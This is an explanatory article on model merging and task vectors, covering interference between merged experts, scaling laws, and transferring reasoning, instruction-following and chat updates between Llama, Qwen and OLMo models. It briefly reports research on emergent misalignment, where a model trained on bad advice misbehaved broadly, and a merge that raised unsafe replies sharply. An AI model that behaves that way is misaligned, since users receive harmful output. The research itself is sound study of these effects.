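| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Many | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Joint training reaches the best value after the first step and stops. The experts train separately, so each continues until it has made the whole correction, and adding their weight changes makes the correction twice. When the experts are fully trained, the merged model has the same error as the untrained one.

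A coefficient of 0.5 would fix this case, which helps explain why the best coefficient for a plain sum usually falls as more experts are added. But the same coefficient applies to every weight, so if only one expert needed to change some other weight, it would halve that change unnecessarily.

In general, the error depends on how quickly each task's gradient changes as the weights change, and on how much the joint gradient differs from the task's own. Both effects accumulate during training. In the bound that Zhou and colleagues derive for simple feed-forward networks, the factor for training length is k(k − 1)/2 after k steps, so it grows from 1 after two steps to 45 after ten.

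The exact result does not cover real fine-tuning. Developers compute each step from a small batch of examples, so a single pass through the data involves many steps, and they mostly use more elaborate algorithms than plain gradient descent. Experiments suggest that the account still roughly applies. On seven image tasks, gradients from the first five passes pointed in much the same direction as those from the first (a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). Zhou and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers fine-tuned experts briefly, merged them, and repeated the cycle from the merged model. For the same total training, merging more often gave better results, and merging after every step would be equivalent to joint training.

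This makes joint training the natural baseline for a merged model. If a merged model matches a jointly trained one, merging has avoided the joint training run, and perhaps also the need to pool data that the owners could not share. The match is not evidence that weight arithmetic can create abilities that ordinary training cannot. Anyone who claims that a merged model has a new skill should therefore report how well each expert performs and how well a single model trained on the same combined data performs.

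A model made by adding separately trained updates could still outperform a jointly trained one, because the theorem describes only how close their weights are, and a small difference in weights could favour either model. Joint training can also strengthen unwanted behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that training one model with 14 billion weights on bad advice from four domains together caused more misbehaviour than adding separately trained updates could account for.

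### What happens as experts are added

In the original image experiments, merging two task vectors kept an average of 98.9% of the experts' accuracy, while merging all eight kept at most 91.2%. A graph in the paper by Ilharco and colleagues still shows the score rising steadily as more task vectors are added, because the score is the average accuracy on all eight tasks, including those whose vectors are not yet in the merge.

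Suppose the unedited model scores 70% of an expert's accuracy on every task and adding two vectors affects only their own tasks. The average over eight tasks is then (2 × 98.9 + 6 × 70)/8, or about 77%. With all eight vectors it is 91%. The average rises by 14 points, while the score on the first two tasks falls, probably by several points. The average is the right measure for someone who needs one model for all eight tasks, but interference should be measured by the score on the tasks already in the merge.

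Yadav, Vu and colleagues ran a much larger test on PaLM-2, a Google language model, in versions with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion weights. At each size, they fine-tuned eight experts from the base model and eight from an instruction-tuned version, for tasks such as summarisation, question answering and sentiment analysis. They then merged two, four, six or eight experts by four methods, with three random choices of experts for each setting, for a total of 384 merges.

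Merging kept more of the experts' performance when the experts were made from an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model. At 8 billion weights, merging two experts kept 91% of their performance with the instruction-tuned model and 66% with the base model. Merging eight kept 86% and 39%, respectively. Larger models also kept more, with few exceptions, and at 64 billion weights the instruction-tuned merges came close to the experts. At that size the choice of merging method hardly mattered, and plain averaging did about as well as TIES or a combination of DARE and TIES.

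Yadav and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes the weights more disentangled. Part of the gap is probably also due to an instruction-tuned model already being able to do many of these tasks to some extent. Even if a merge contributed nothing, the instruction-tuned model would keep a fair share of the experts' scores, while a base model would keep less.

The study also tested the merged models on four kinds of task that no expert had trained on, such as choosing the right ending for a sentence or working out what a pronoun refers to. The merged models usually beat the model they started from on these tasks. For the instruction-tuned models with 24 and 64 billion weights, the advantage grew with each added expert, and merges of more than six experts beat a model trained jointly on all eight tasks. The gradient account does not predict this. The researchers guess that averaging over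 many experts cancels out noise in the individual ones.

Performance improved on unfamiliar tasks, but these results do not show which of the four outcomes produced the improvement. The starting models could already do the tasks to some degree, and the scores are relative to their performance. No one tested whether good prompts and repeated attempts would have brought the starting models up to the same level. The biggest gain, about 30%, was for the 64-billion-weight base model, and the researchers attribute its size to that model's poor ability to follow instructions without examples.

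### A law for the average merge

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tried to predict the return on each extra expert. They fine-tuned nine experts (five for branches of mathematics, three for sciences and one for code) from each of seven models in the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They made 10,866 merged models and measured cross-entropy, which is low when a model gives high probability to the actual next token of a held-out text. For k experts, the average over many choices of experts closely followed the formula

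loss = L + A/(k + b)

Here L is a floor that no number of experts can get below, A sets the size of the possible gain and b is a small correction. Larger models have lower floors and mostly smaller values of A. If b is zero, each doubling of the number of experts halves the distance to the floor. The gain from each further expert shrinks roughly as 1/k². In the experiments, five experts gave 85% of the improvement available from nine, and six gave 90%. Measurements with one, two and four experts were enough to forecast the rest of the curve.

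In the theory behind the formula, this gain comes from averaging. The coefficients add up to the same total for any number of experts, so each of k experts gets a share of 1/k, and merging amounts to averaging the task vectors. Suppose the best compromise for some weight is 0.5, and that half the experts set it to 0 and half to 1. A single expert is always off by 0.5, which is a squared error of 0.25. The average of four experts picked independently has an expected squared error of 0.0625, a quarter as much. This expected error keeps shrinking as k grows, and the loss falls with it.

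The formula therefore describes how quickly a merge of randomly chosen experts approaches a good compromise across the domains. Each expert's share of the merge shrinks as experts are added, which is consistent with the falling scores in the image and PaLM-2 experiments. Those experiments compared the merge with each specialist on its own task. Adding experts helps a developer who wants reasonable performance in nine domains, but not one who wants to keep the full skill of a single expert.

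Wang and colleagues do not claim that the formula predicts benchmark scores. In their tests on two Llama models, the scores improved up to about three experts and then levelled off, and they varied much more between merges. The formula also omits how much training each expert received, which the researchers held fixed.

### Measuring the interaction itself

Most of these studies judge a merged model by its accuracy or loss. But a merged model can score below an expert because its coefficient was too small, even if the vectors don't interact. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) introduces a measure that separates the effect of a small coefficient from interaction between the vectors.

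They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights on mathematics, coding, instruction following and safe responses, using 3,000 examples for each task. They mostly used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains two small matrices for each large one. The product of the small matrices is the change to the large one, so it serves as a task vector. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds, and scaled all the vectors to the same length because a short vector would seem harmless just because it changes the model very little.

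For each pair of tasks they then followed these steps:

1. Build models with weights θ₀ + ατ_A + βτ_B, where α and β each take the values 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.2. This gives a grid of 49 models, of which 36 contain some of both vectors.
2. Give each model a prompt and record its logits, the raw scores for every possible next token, which the model converts into probabilities.
3. For each of the 36 mixed models, predict the logits from three others: the logits with A's vector alone, plus those with B's alone, minus those of the starting model.
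4. Convert the predicted logits into probabilities and compare them with the mixed model's actual probabilities.

In the toy network above, with both weights raised by 1, the third step gives a prediction of 9 + 8 − 6 = 11, while the true output is 12. The difference of 1 comes only from combining the two changes. Unlike the first-order expansion, the prediction already accounts for any nonlinearity in the effect of a single vector, because it uses the measured output of each single-vector model at the same coefficient.

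The researchers compared probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no token in common. The interaction ratio is the average divergence between the actual and predicted distributions, divided by the average divergence between the mixed model and the starting model. A ratio of 5% means that, by this measure, the unpredicted part is a twentieth as large as the whole effect of the edit.

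The table gives the ratios for the model with 1.5 billion weights. Both pairs in it use the same code vectors.

| Type of prompt | Code + mathematics | Code + safety | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 |
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | 6.0 |
| Instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | 7.6 |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | 2.0 |

On code prompts, the code and safety vectors interact more than three times as strongly as the code and mathematics vectors. On mathematics prompts, the two pairs barely differ. The difference between the pairs on code and instruction prompts also appeared in the smaller and larger Qwen models, in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and in a small model trained with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. It was larger at 7 billion weights (9.5 points on code prompts) than at 1.5 billion. This is consistent with the PaLM-2 results, since a larger model can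 keep more of its experts' skill and still show a bigger difference between two pairs.

Zhu and colleagues found a ratio of at most 0.5% when they combined a code vector with a random vector of the same length. Combining two code vectors from different training runs gave a ratio of 9.3% on code prompts, higher than for code and safety. They had expected two versions of the same task to add up almost perfectly. The earlier example of two experts that both correct the same weight suggests a reason: the two code vectors make some of the same corrections, so their sum goes too far. The ratio measures how much the merged model differs from the prediction, not whether the difference makes its answers better or worse.

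### Predicting interference for new pairs

Zhu and colleagues next tested whether they could predict which tasks would interact. Before training on two new tasks, summarising and translating from English to French, they predicted that both would interact strongly with instruction-following and safety, moderately with code and weakly with mathematics. Each of the four "strong" pairs should therefore have a higher ratio than each of the two "weak" pairs, which gives eight predictions. All eight held when the researchers averaged over six types of prompt. The ratios were 9.4% to 16.6% for the strong pairs, and 6.1% and 8.5% for the weak ones.

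Getting all eight predictions right is weaker evidence than eight independent successes would be, because the comparisons share the same few models. The researchers could have assigned their labels in only twelve ways, and only theirs gets all eight right, so a random choice would have done as well one time in twelve (p = 0.083). The finer predictions were less accurate, with strong pairs exceeding moderate ones in only five of eight cases. Accuracy again depended on the type of prompt. The eight broader predictions all held on instruction, safety and summarising prompts, but only four held on code prompts and three on mathematics prompts.

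Comparing the weight changes or the training data did not predict which new pairs would interact. For now, to find out whether two experts will interfere, a developer has to merge them and test the merged model on the kinds of input it will receive.

### How the prompt format can hide interference

The layout of the prompt mattered as much as its subject. Zhu and colleagues gave the 1.5-billion-weight models the same 60 programming problems, taken from public tests, in three forms. In plain form, the ratio for code and safety was 6.9 points higher than for code and mathematics. In the template used in fine-tuning, which adds a standard instruction and headings around each question, the difference fell to 0.3 points. In a chat template that the experts had never trained on, it was 12.5 points, although the researchers had predicted that this template would also make the difference disappear.

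The figure that dropped from 6.9 to 0.3 is the difference between two pairs of tasks, expressed as a ratio, so the drop does not show that the vectors stopped interacting. The researchers cite a companion study that traces the drop to the ratio's denominator, the total movement from the starting model. With prompts in the training format, the fine-tuned models move much further from the starting model, as expected, since they learned to respond to that format. If the total movement grows twentyfold and the interaction stays the same, a ratio of 8% becomes 0.4%.

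Whether this counts as hidden interference depends on how people will use the model. If every prompt uses the training template, a small ratio in that format is reassuring, because the interaction is minor compared with what the experts contribute. But if users write plain text, or a product wraps their questions in another template, the result in the training format is a poor guide. Developers commonly test merged models with instruction-style prompts, often in the same layout as the training data, so they may be testing the case where interference is least visible.

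Benchmarks that run the model's code and count correct programs gave inconclusive results. The researchers compared how far each of the two merges' pass@1 scores departed from the sum of the separate effects. On one set of problems, the departure was 4.1 points larger for the code and safety merge than for the other merge (95% interval −2.4 to 12.6). On the other set, it was 0.1 points smaller (95% interval −2.7 to 2.4). The researchers say that these benchmarks miss the interference, as tests using the training template do. The first interval is too wide to support that, because it includes both no difference and a large one.

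The main measurements also cover only the first token of each reply. Over whole reference answers, the difference between the pairs was 3.7 points on code and 1.9 on mathematics, where there had been almost no difference at the first token. A merged model may therefore begin an answer as predicted but depart from the prediction later, which matters most for models that write long chains of reasoning.

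Anyone testing a merged model should ask it, its experts and the starting model the same questions in several formats: the training template, plain text and the template the finished product will use. If the merged model falls behind its experts in only some formats, a single benchmark score would depend on which format the tester chose.

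## Can a skill be moved from one model to another by addition?

To transfer a skill, a developer adds one model's weight changes to a different model that has already had its own training. If this works for reasoning, the developer could reuse the results of someone else's reinforcement learning instead of paying to run their own.

### A vector for reasoning

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, report doing this with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. At each size, they took two published copies that had trained on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. One copy had learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the other by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The reasoning vector is the difference between their weights:

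v = θ_GRPO − θ_SFT

Since both copies were trained on the same problems, the subtraction should cancel what they learned about those problems and leave what reinforcement learning added. But v also equals τ_GRPO − τ_SFT, so adding it may partly reverse the effects of supervised fine-tuning. This problem would not arise if the GRPO copy had started from the SFT copy, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it did.

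The researchers added v, with a coefficient of 1, to the official Qwen2.5-Instruct model of the same size. They tested the resulting model with and without the prompt "Think step by step". The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the GRPO model was the donor.

| Test | Weights | Unedited | Donor with prompt | Vector | Vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.5B | 45.1 | 46.8 | 47.7 | 50.0 |
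| GSM8K | 7B | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.5B | 54.9 | 51.8 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7B | 76.8 | 76.2 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter checks) | 1.5B | 51.2 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter checks) | 7B | 71.3 | 72.0 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 1.5B | 25.6 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 27.2 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 7B | 39.6 | 37.0 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
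| BigBenchHard (five logic and arithmetic tasks) | 1.5B | 6.7 | 16.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 |
| BigBenchHard (five logic and arithmetic tasks) | 7B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

The vector alone raised nine of the ten scores, and the vector with the prompt raised all ten.

### Did the vector carry reasoning?

The experiment did not test the unedited model with the prompt, so the prompt's own effect is unknown. Only the gains measured without the prompt are clearly due to the vector. On GSM8K, these were 2.6 of the 4.9 points gained by the smaller model and 3.6 of the 5.0 points gained by the larger one.

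Each score also comes from a single run, as Zbeeb and colleagues acknowledge. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points means solving fewer than four more problems. In a separate robustness test on GSM8K, the unedited smaller model scored 45.7%, and the same model with the vector and prompt scored 49.4%, a gain of 3.7 points instead of 4.9.

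The unedited scores are also surprisingly low. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model of similar size, solved 86.5% of GSM8K, and that even its base model solved 56.6%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is probably not worse at mathematics, since it averaged 47.3% across six mathematics benchmarks in *RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), while the Llama instruct model averaged 35.6%. The Qwen model's unedited score of 55.3% on GSM8K therefore probably reflects the prompt, the grading or a length limit more than its ability. If the unedited model can solve well over 60% of these problems under better conditions, a rise to 60.3% is elicitation.

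The largest gain, on BigBenchHard, seems even more likely to come from correcting the format of the model's answers. Two of the five tasks offer seven possible answers and one offers four, while the other two require the model to write its own. Guessing at random on the three multiple-choice tasks and failing every question on the other two would give an average of 10.7%. Without the vector, the smaller model scored only 6.7%, which suggests that the grader could not parse many of its answers. Adding the vector raised this model's score by 10.2 points, but raised the larger model's by only 0.9, from 27.3%. Zbeeb and colleagues also noticed that the format of answers became more consistent after they added the vector.

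In another test, subtracting the vector from the smaller model lowered its GSM8K score to 33.4%, almost 12 points below the unedited model. The paper describes the effects of addition and subtraction as symmetric, but the loss was more than twice the gain. A model is also easier to damage than to improve, and the test didn't include a random vector of the same size for comparison. The result shows the vector affects something GSM8K depends on, which could be reasoning or just the ability to answer in the expected format.

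They also varied the coefficient. With the prompt, the smaller model scored 47.2% at 0.5, 50.0% at 1 and 48.1% at 1.5. This smooth peak suggests that the vector contributes something, but the sweep lacks the most useful point, a coefficient of 0, which would show the score with the prompt but without the vector.

Other results suggest that the vector carried more than memorised answers. It still raised the smaller model's score by 2.6 to 3.7 points when the researchers made the GSM8K problems longer, added irrelevant numbers and typing errors, or shuffled the sentences. A vector from training on code raised the GSM8K score by 2.1 points. Better reasoning would explain such broad gains, but so would a habit of writing out more steps and marking the final answer clearly.

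The donor's own scores also weaken the claim of transfer. It scored only 1.7 points above the smaller unedited model on GSM8K, even with the help of the prompt, and scored below the unedited model on HumanEval at both sizes. The paper also does not identify any problems that only the donor could solve.

### Adding instruction following to a thinking model

Thinking models often solve a hard problem but ignore a word limit or a required layout. To correct this, Huang, Liu and colleagues added the task vector of an instruct model to a thinking model. In their main experiment, the task vector came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the thinking model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger reasoning model R1.

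The researchers first compared the two models' task vectors and found that their main directions were nearly perpendicular in every layer, with similarities below 0.1. They inferred that the two abilities would interfere very little. This inference is weak, because updates for the same skill can be just as close to perpendicular. Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026, *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*) fine-tuned two related models on the same 100,000 mathematics examples and got task vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.009.

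A thinking model writes a marker between its reasoning and its answer. After plain addition, this marker was missing from 6.4% of replies to IFEval, a test of instruction following. Without it, the reasoning runs into the answer, and a reply that should have fifty words may have thousands.

RAIN-Merging prevents this by removing the part of the task vector that acts on the markers. If a weight matrix W receives the input h, it outputs Wh. Adding a change Δ to the matrix adds Δh to the output, so the change has no effect on any input for which Δh = 0. The method has three steps:

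1. Run the thinking model on 150 reasoning examples and record the inputs that each matrix receives at the markers.
2. Remove from each row of Δ the part that lies along those inputs.
3. Add the rest of Δ to the thinking model.

Suppose one row of Δ is (0.3, 0.1) and the input at the marker is (1, 1). The row would change the output by 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Its part along (1, 1) is (0.2, 0.2), and removing that leaves (0.1, −0.1), which changes the output by 0. On the input (1, 0), the new row changes the output by 0.1 instead of 0.3. For many recorded inputs, placed side by side as the columns of a matrix H, Δ becomes Δ(I − HH⁺), where I is the identity matrix and H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H.

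For each matrix, the protection is exact only on the recorded inputs. In a whole model, changes at earlier positions can still affect the marker through attention, the mechanism that carries information between positions. The projection nevertheless reduced the change in the model's predictions at the markers, measured by a standard divergence, from 0.122 to 0.0065, and every reply had the closing marker.

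A further stage uses 365 examples to set separate coefficients for different parts of the model. It raises the coefficient where the words an instruction applies to attend to that instruction, and lowers it where unrelated words do. The table compares the results. GPQA is a test of graduate-level science, and the last column averages mathematics, GPQA, code editing and creative writing.

| Model | Instruction following (four tests) | Mathematics | GPQA | Reasoning and general ability |
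|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 52.9 | 47.3 | 29.8 | 43.3 |
| Thinking model | 44.1 | 64.8 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Plain addition | 46.0 | 64.2 | 42.9 | 49.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the same examples | 45.1 | 62.6 | 41.9 | 49.5 |
| RAIN-Merging | 48.1 | 68.8 | 54.6 | 55.6 |

The merge closed about 45% of the gap in instruction following. The 365 examples came from IFEval, one of the four tests, and the IFEval score rose the most, from 55.5% to 63.2%. But scores on the other three also rose, by 2.4 to 2.9 points, so overlap with the test cannot explain the whole improvement.

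The mathematics and science scores also rose, which is odd because the donor was much worse at both. Huang, Liu and colleagues suggest that following instructions better improves the chain of thought. Their own ratings support a simpler explanation: the merged model apparently reasoned about as well as before but more often gave the answer that its reasoning supported. A judge model scored the internal coherence of the reasoning on AIME problems at 4.5 out of 5 both before and after the merge, while its rating of how well the final answer matched the reasoning rose from 3.6 to 4.1.

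The pattern was similar on MathIF, a test that attaches instructions to mathematics problems. The share of correct answers barely changed, from 53.8% to 54.8%, but the share of replies that were correct and also followed the instructions rose from 12.6% to 20.5%. The instruct model alone scored 19.8%.

Merges of Qwen models with 1.5, 14 and 32 billion weights, and of a Llama model with 8 billion, also improved on the thinking model. The gain in instruction following was smallest at 32 billion weights (56.1 to 56.9), where the instruct model was only a point ahead of the thinking model.

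### Moving an update to a new version

The two 7B models in the main RAIN-Merging experiment came from different versions of Qwen2.5. DeepSeek built its model on Qwen2.5-Math, which is specialised in mathematics, while the instruct model came from the general version. Fine-tuning updates can therefore still work when the model that receives them has had some further training. Several groups have used this to avoid repeating post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant.

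In *Chat Vector*, an early example, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) subtracted Llama 2's weights from those of its chat version and added the difference to a copy of Llama 2 further trained on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text. GPT-4 rated this model's answers to 80 questions at 7.03 out of 10, compared with 6.13 for a copy fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese examples.

Adding the chat vector to a second Chinese model also gave it a tendency to answer in English, so only 20.9% of its replies to safety questions were in Chinese. Halving the coefficient restored Chinese replies, but the quality rating fell from 7.07 to 4.61, and unsafe replies to prompts involving insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. Huang, Li and colleagues got better results by first fine-tuning the model in Chinese, then adding half the vector, which kept every reply in Chinese and gave a rating of 7.89.

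Newer studies use Llama 3 and 3.1, for which Meta released both base and instruct models. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, added the Llama 3 instruct update to the Llama 3.1 base model. With 70 billion weights, the result averaged about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's score over twelve benchmarks. The old Llama 3 Instruct also averaged 95%, so adding its update to the new base model worked about as well as keeping the old instruct model. With 8 billion weights, the figures are 90% for the new combination and 89% for the old model.

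The transferred update reproduces the post-training it came from, including its limits. Lin and colleagues show this most clearly by moving updates in both directions between the 8-billion-weight versions. Here are the scores on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Base model | No update | With the 3.0 update | With the 3.1 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 | 17.3 | 28.8 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |

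The choice of update matters far more than the choice of base. Replacing the older base model's own update with the newer one raises its score by 16 points, so the improvement in Meta's post-training transfers with the weight changes. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the reasoning vector result, because the baseline is a model that already follows instructions. It remains unclear whether the update adds mathematical skill or helps the base model use what it already has, since neither study gave the base models many attempts.

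Comparing an updated model only with its base model can be very misleading. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the Llama 3 base model with 70 billion weights scored 4.4% on GSM8K, while the 8-billion-weight version scored 50.3%. The larger model surely isn't worse at arithmetic, so most of its jump to more than 90% after an update was added must come from a change in the format of its answers.

Specialised knowledge transfers fairly well. Cao and colleagues added the weight update from a medical version of Llama 3 to the Llama 3.1 base model. On six medical tests, the resulting model averaged 89.8%, compared with 93.0% for the original medical model and 77.5% for the general Llama 3 Instruct. It kept about four fifths of the medical model's advantage over Instruct.

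Another experiment added the instruct update to Llama 3.1 base models that had been trained further on a document about an unfamiliar subject. The resulting models answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document, while the official instruct models answered none. The knowledge came from the extra training, and the arithmetic restored the ability to follow instructions. That ability was only partly restored in the smaller model, which scored 56.5% on a test of calling software tools, compared with 67.9% for the official instruct model.

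Lin and colleagues tried the same approach with languages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala, and added each update to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy. It fell slightly in Sinhala, where Llama 3.1 already outperformed the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. The Turkish starting score was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the gain may again come from answering in the right format.

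Weight updates can also transfer between model variants with different post-training. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) distilled the instruct and thinking variants of Qwen3-4B into student models. It reports that the resulting weight changes also worked on students of other variants, and that the changes from the thinking variant did about as well as direct distillation, which takes more resources.

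### When the update doesn't fit

To find out when transfer fails, Lin and colleagues used checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights. Pretraining had two stages, the first on general web text and the second on higher-quality text with more science and mathematics. They fine-tuned five checkpoints on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added each resulting weight update to the other checkpoints. The table gives GSM8K scores for four of the checkpoints.

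| Checkpoint receiving the update | No update | Update from early stage 1 | From end of stage 1 | From middle of stage 2 | From end of stage 2 | Fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage 1 | 13.2 | – | 14.3 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 45.1 |
| End of stage 1 | 24.4 | 32.0 | – | 22.6 | 24.0 | 60.4 |
| Middle of stage 2 | 64.5 | 27.5 | 68.6 | – | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| End of stage 2 | 65.5 | 19.6 | 70.3 | 77.1 | – | 75.5 |

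Between the two late checkpoints, transfer worked about as well as direct fine-tuning, but adding the earliest update to the final checkpoint cut its score from 65.5% to 19.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two models are close together in weight space, and that stronger models make better use of it.

Distance cannot fully explain the results, because transfer between these two checkpoints worked in only one direction. The update from the end of stage 1 raised the final checkpoint's score by almost 5 points, but the final checkpoint's update did not improve the model at the end of stage 1. A likely reason is that the final checkpoint had already learned most of the mathematics in pretraining. Fine-tuning added only 10 points to its score, and the update contains only that last improvement, which relied on an ability the earlier model lacked.

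Adding an update can still work when the two models' training differs by a fairly large amount. Qin and colleagues moved updates from ordinary language models to diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in the tokens over several passes, in a flexible order. Developers often make a diffusion model by training an ordinary one further, sometimes on hundreds of billions of tokens. Adding the Qwen2.5-7B instruct update to Dream-7B, a diffusion model built from the same base, raised its score on 500 MATH problems by 19.4 points.

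In the controlled experiment with 100,000 mathematics examples, adding the ordinary model's update to the diffusion model produced much of the improvement that direct fine-tuning did. This update and the one from direct fine-tuning were almost perpendicular as lists of weight changes, but they changed the diffusion model's final-layer activations in more similar directions than a random vector did. Qin and colleagues chose the coefficient on one benchmark and kept it for the others, where transferring an instruct update raised scores by 4.8 points on average.

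### Across sizes and families

All these transfers were between models with matching weight matrices and a common ancestor. Llama and Qwen models don't have this relation, and Zbeeb and colleagues leave transfer between them as an open question.

Some newer methods try to translate an update into the receiving model's coordinates before adding it. They run both models on a small set of inputs and look for a rotation that brings one model's activations as close as possible to the other's. Suppose Δ is the donor's update to a weight matrix, and the rotations R_in and R_out translate that matrix's inputs and outputs from the donor's coordinates to the receiving model's. The translated update is then R_out Δ R_inᵀ. R_inᵀ converts the receiving model's input into the donor's coordinates, Δ acts on it, and R_out converts the result back.

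*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses rotations of this kind to match an update's effect on activations across models of different widths. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) also aligns the gradients on the output side, because fine-tuning computes its changes from both activations and gradients. Both papers report better results than earlier methods on image and language tasks. But plain addition is easy to beat when the two models' coordinates don't correspond. A convincing test would compare the translated update with direct fine-tuning of the receiving model, as the OLMo experiment did.

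### What transfer saves

Transfer saves the training run and data that the receiving model would otherwise need. The Turkish update took 30,000 training steps on four GPUs, and adding it to the next version of Llama took no further training. RAIN-Merging ran in 21 minutes, compared with 120 for fine-tuning on the same examples. These savings recur whenever a company releases a new base model close enough to the old one.

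Even a poor transfer can be a useful starting point for fine-tuning. Adding the earliest OLMo update to the final checkpoint reduced its GSM8K score to 19.6%, but further fine-tuning raised it to 78.6%, three points above fine-tuning without the transfer. The 78.6% result also includes the training that produced the update, so the comparison does not hold total training constant.

Someone must still have trained the skill into a compatible model and published the weights from before and after that training. Zbeeb and colleagues acknowledge that their method reuses this training and doesn't remove the need for it. The receiving model must also have the abilities that the update builds on, as the OLMo checkpoints show.

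## Can a merged model do what none of its sources could?

A merged model might improve on its sources in three ways. It might have several skills when each source had one, score higher than every source on a task that one of them was trained for, or solve tasks that need two skills at once. People describe all three as new capabilities, but only the third could be a new skill.

There is good evidence that one model can hold several skills. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B into five separate experts in mathematics, science, code, instruction following and tool use. They then added the five task vectors with a coefficient of 0.6. The merged model averaged 63.7% over eight benchmarks, compared with 63.9% for the experts, each tested on its own subject. With an 8-billion-weight model, the figures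 were 53.7% and 53.8%. But on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar kinds of instruction, the 4-billion-weight merged model scored only 41.0%, compared with 49.0% for the instruction-following expert.

### Beating a specialist at its own task

*No Task Vector Is an Island* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether merging two models trained for the same task can produce a model that outperforms both. The first was an expert trained by reinforcement learning, and the second was a student trained from that expert by on-policy distillation.

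In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer instead of training on the teacher's, and the teacher computes the probability it would give each token. The training signal for each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the signal is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the signal is about −1.4, and training makes the token less likely. The student gets feedback on every token, including those that follow its own mistakes, rather than one grade for the whole answer.

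The researchers used published experts for two small open models: three for SmolLM3-3B and the five that Wu and colleagues had trained for Qwen3-4B. For each expert, they trained a student from the same starting model on the same prompts. The table shows the results of merging each Qwen student with its own teacher. The scores are averages over three repetitions, and the plain sum uses a coefficient of 1.

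| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (teacher) | 60.1 | 37.5 | 69.5 |
| Student | 59.6 | 37.2 | 68.6 |
| Scaled sum | 60.5 | 37.5 | 68.9 |
| Plain sum | 59.8 | 41.0 | 70.8 |
| TIES | 60.4 | 41.2 | 69.7 |
| TSV-M | 56.5 | 38.5 | 69.3 |

Seven of the twelve merges beat both sources, and the best code merge gained 3.7 points over the teacher. Three of the seven gains are smaller than 0.4 points, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim statistical significance for any of them. They also report the best of the settings they tried for each merging method, which slightly favours the merges.

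Adding two vectors for the same task makes a larger change to the weights, so the gain might come from the size of the change alone. The researchers tested this on SmolLM3 by scaling each source's code vector to the length of the sum. The sum still scored 1.8 points higher than the scaled expert vector and 2.1 points higher than the scaled student vector, so its direction mattered too. They did not look for the best length for each source or run this control on Qwen, where the gain was larger.

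Merging the five Qwen experts with TIES, without any students, also gave 41.2% on code, so the gain did not depend on the distilled student. But in the plain sum of the five experts' vectors, science fell from 45.0% to 35.9%, tool use from 74.0% to 69.5%, and the average over the five subjects from 57.2% to 54.8%.

Merges of students had higher averages than merges of experts in seven of eight comparisons, even though the students were weaker on their own. The best five-subject merge used half of the student's vector and half of the expert's for each subject. It averaged 56.7%, slightly below the separate experts. On SmolLM3, a merge made the same way beat every expert on that expert's own subject, averaging 33.3% against the experts' 31.9%.

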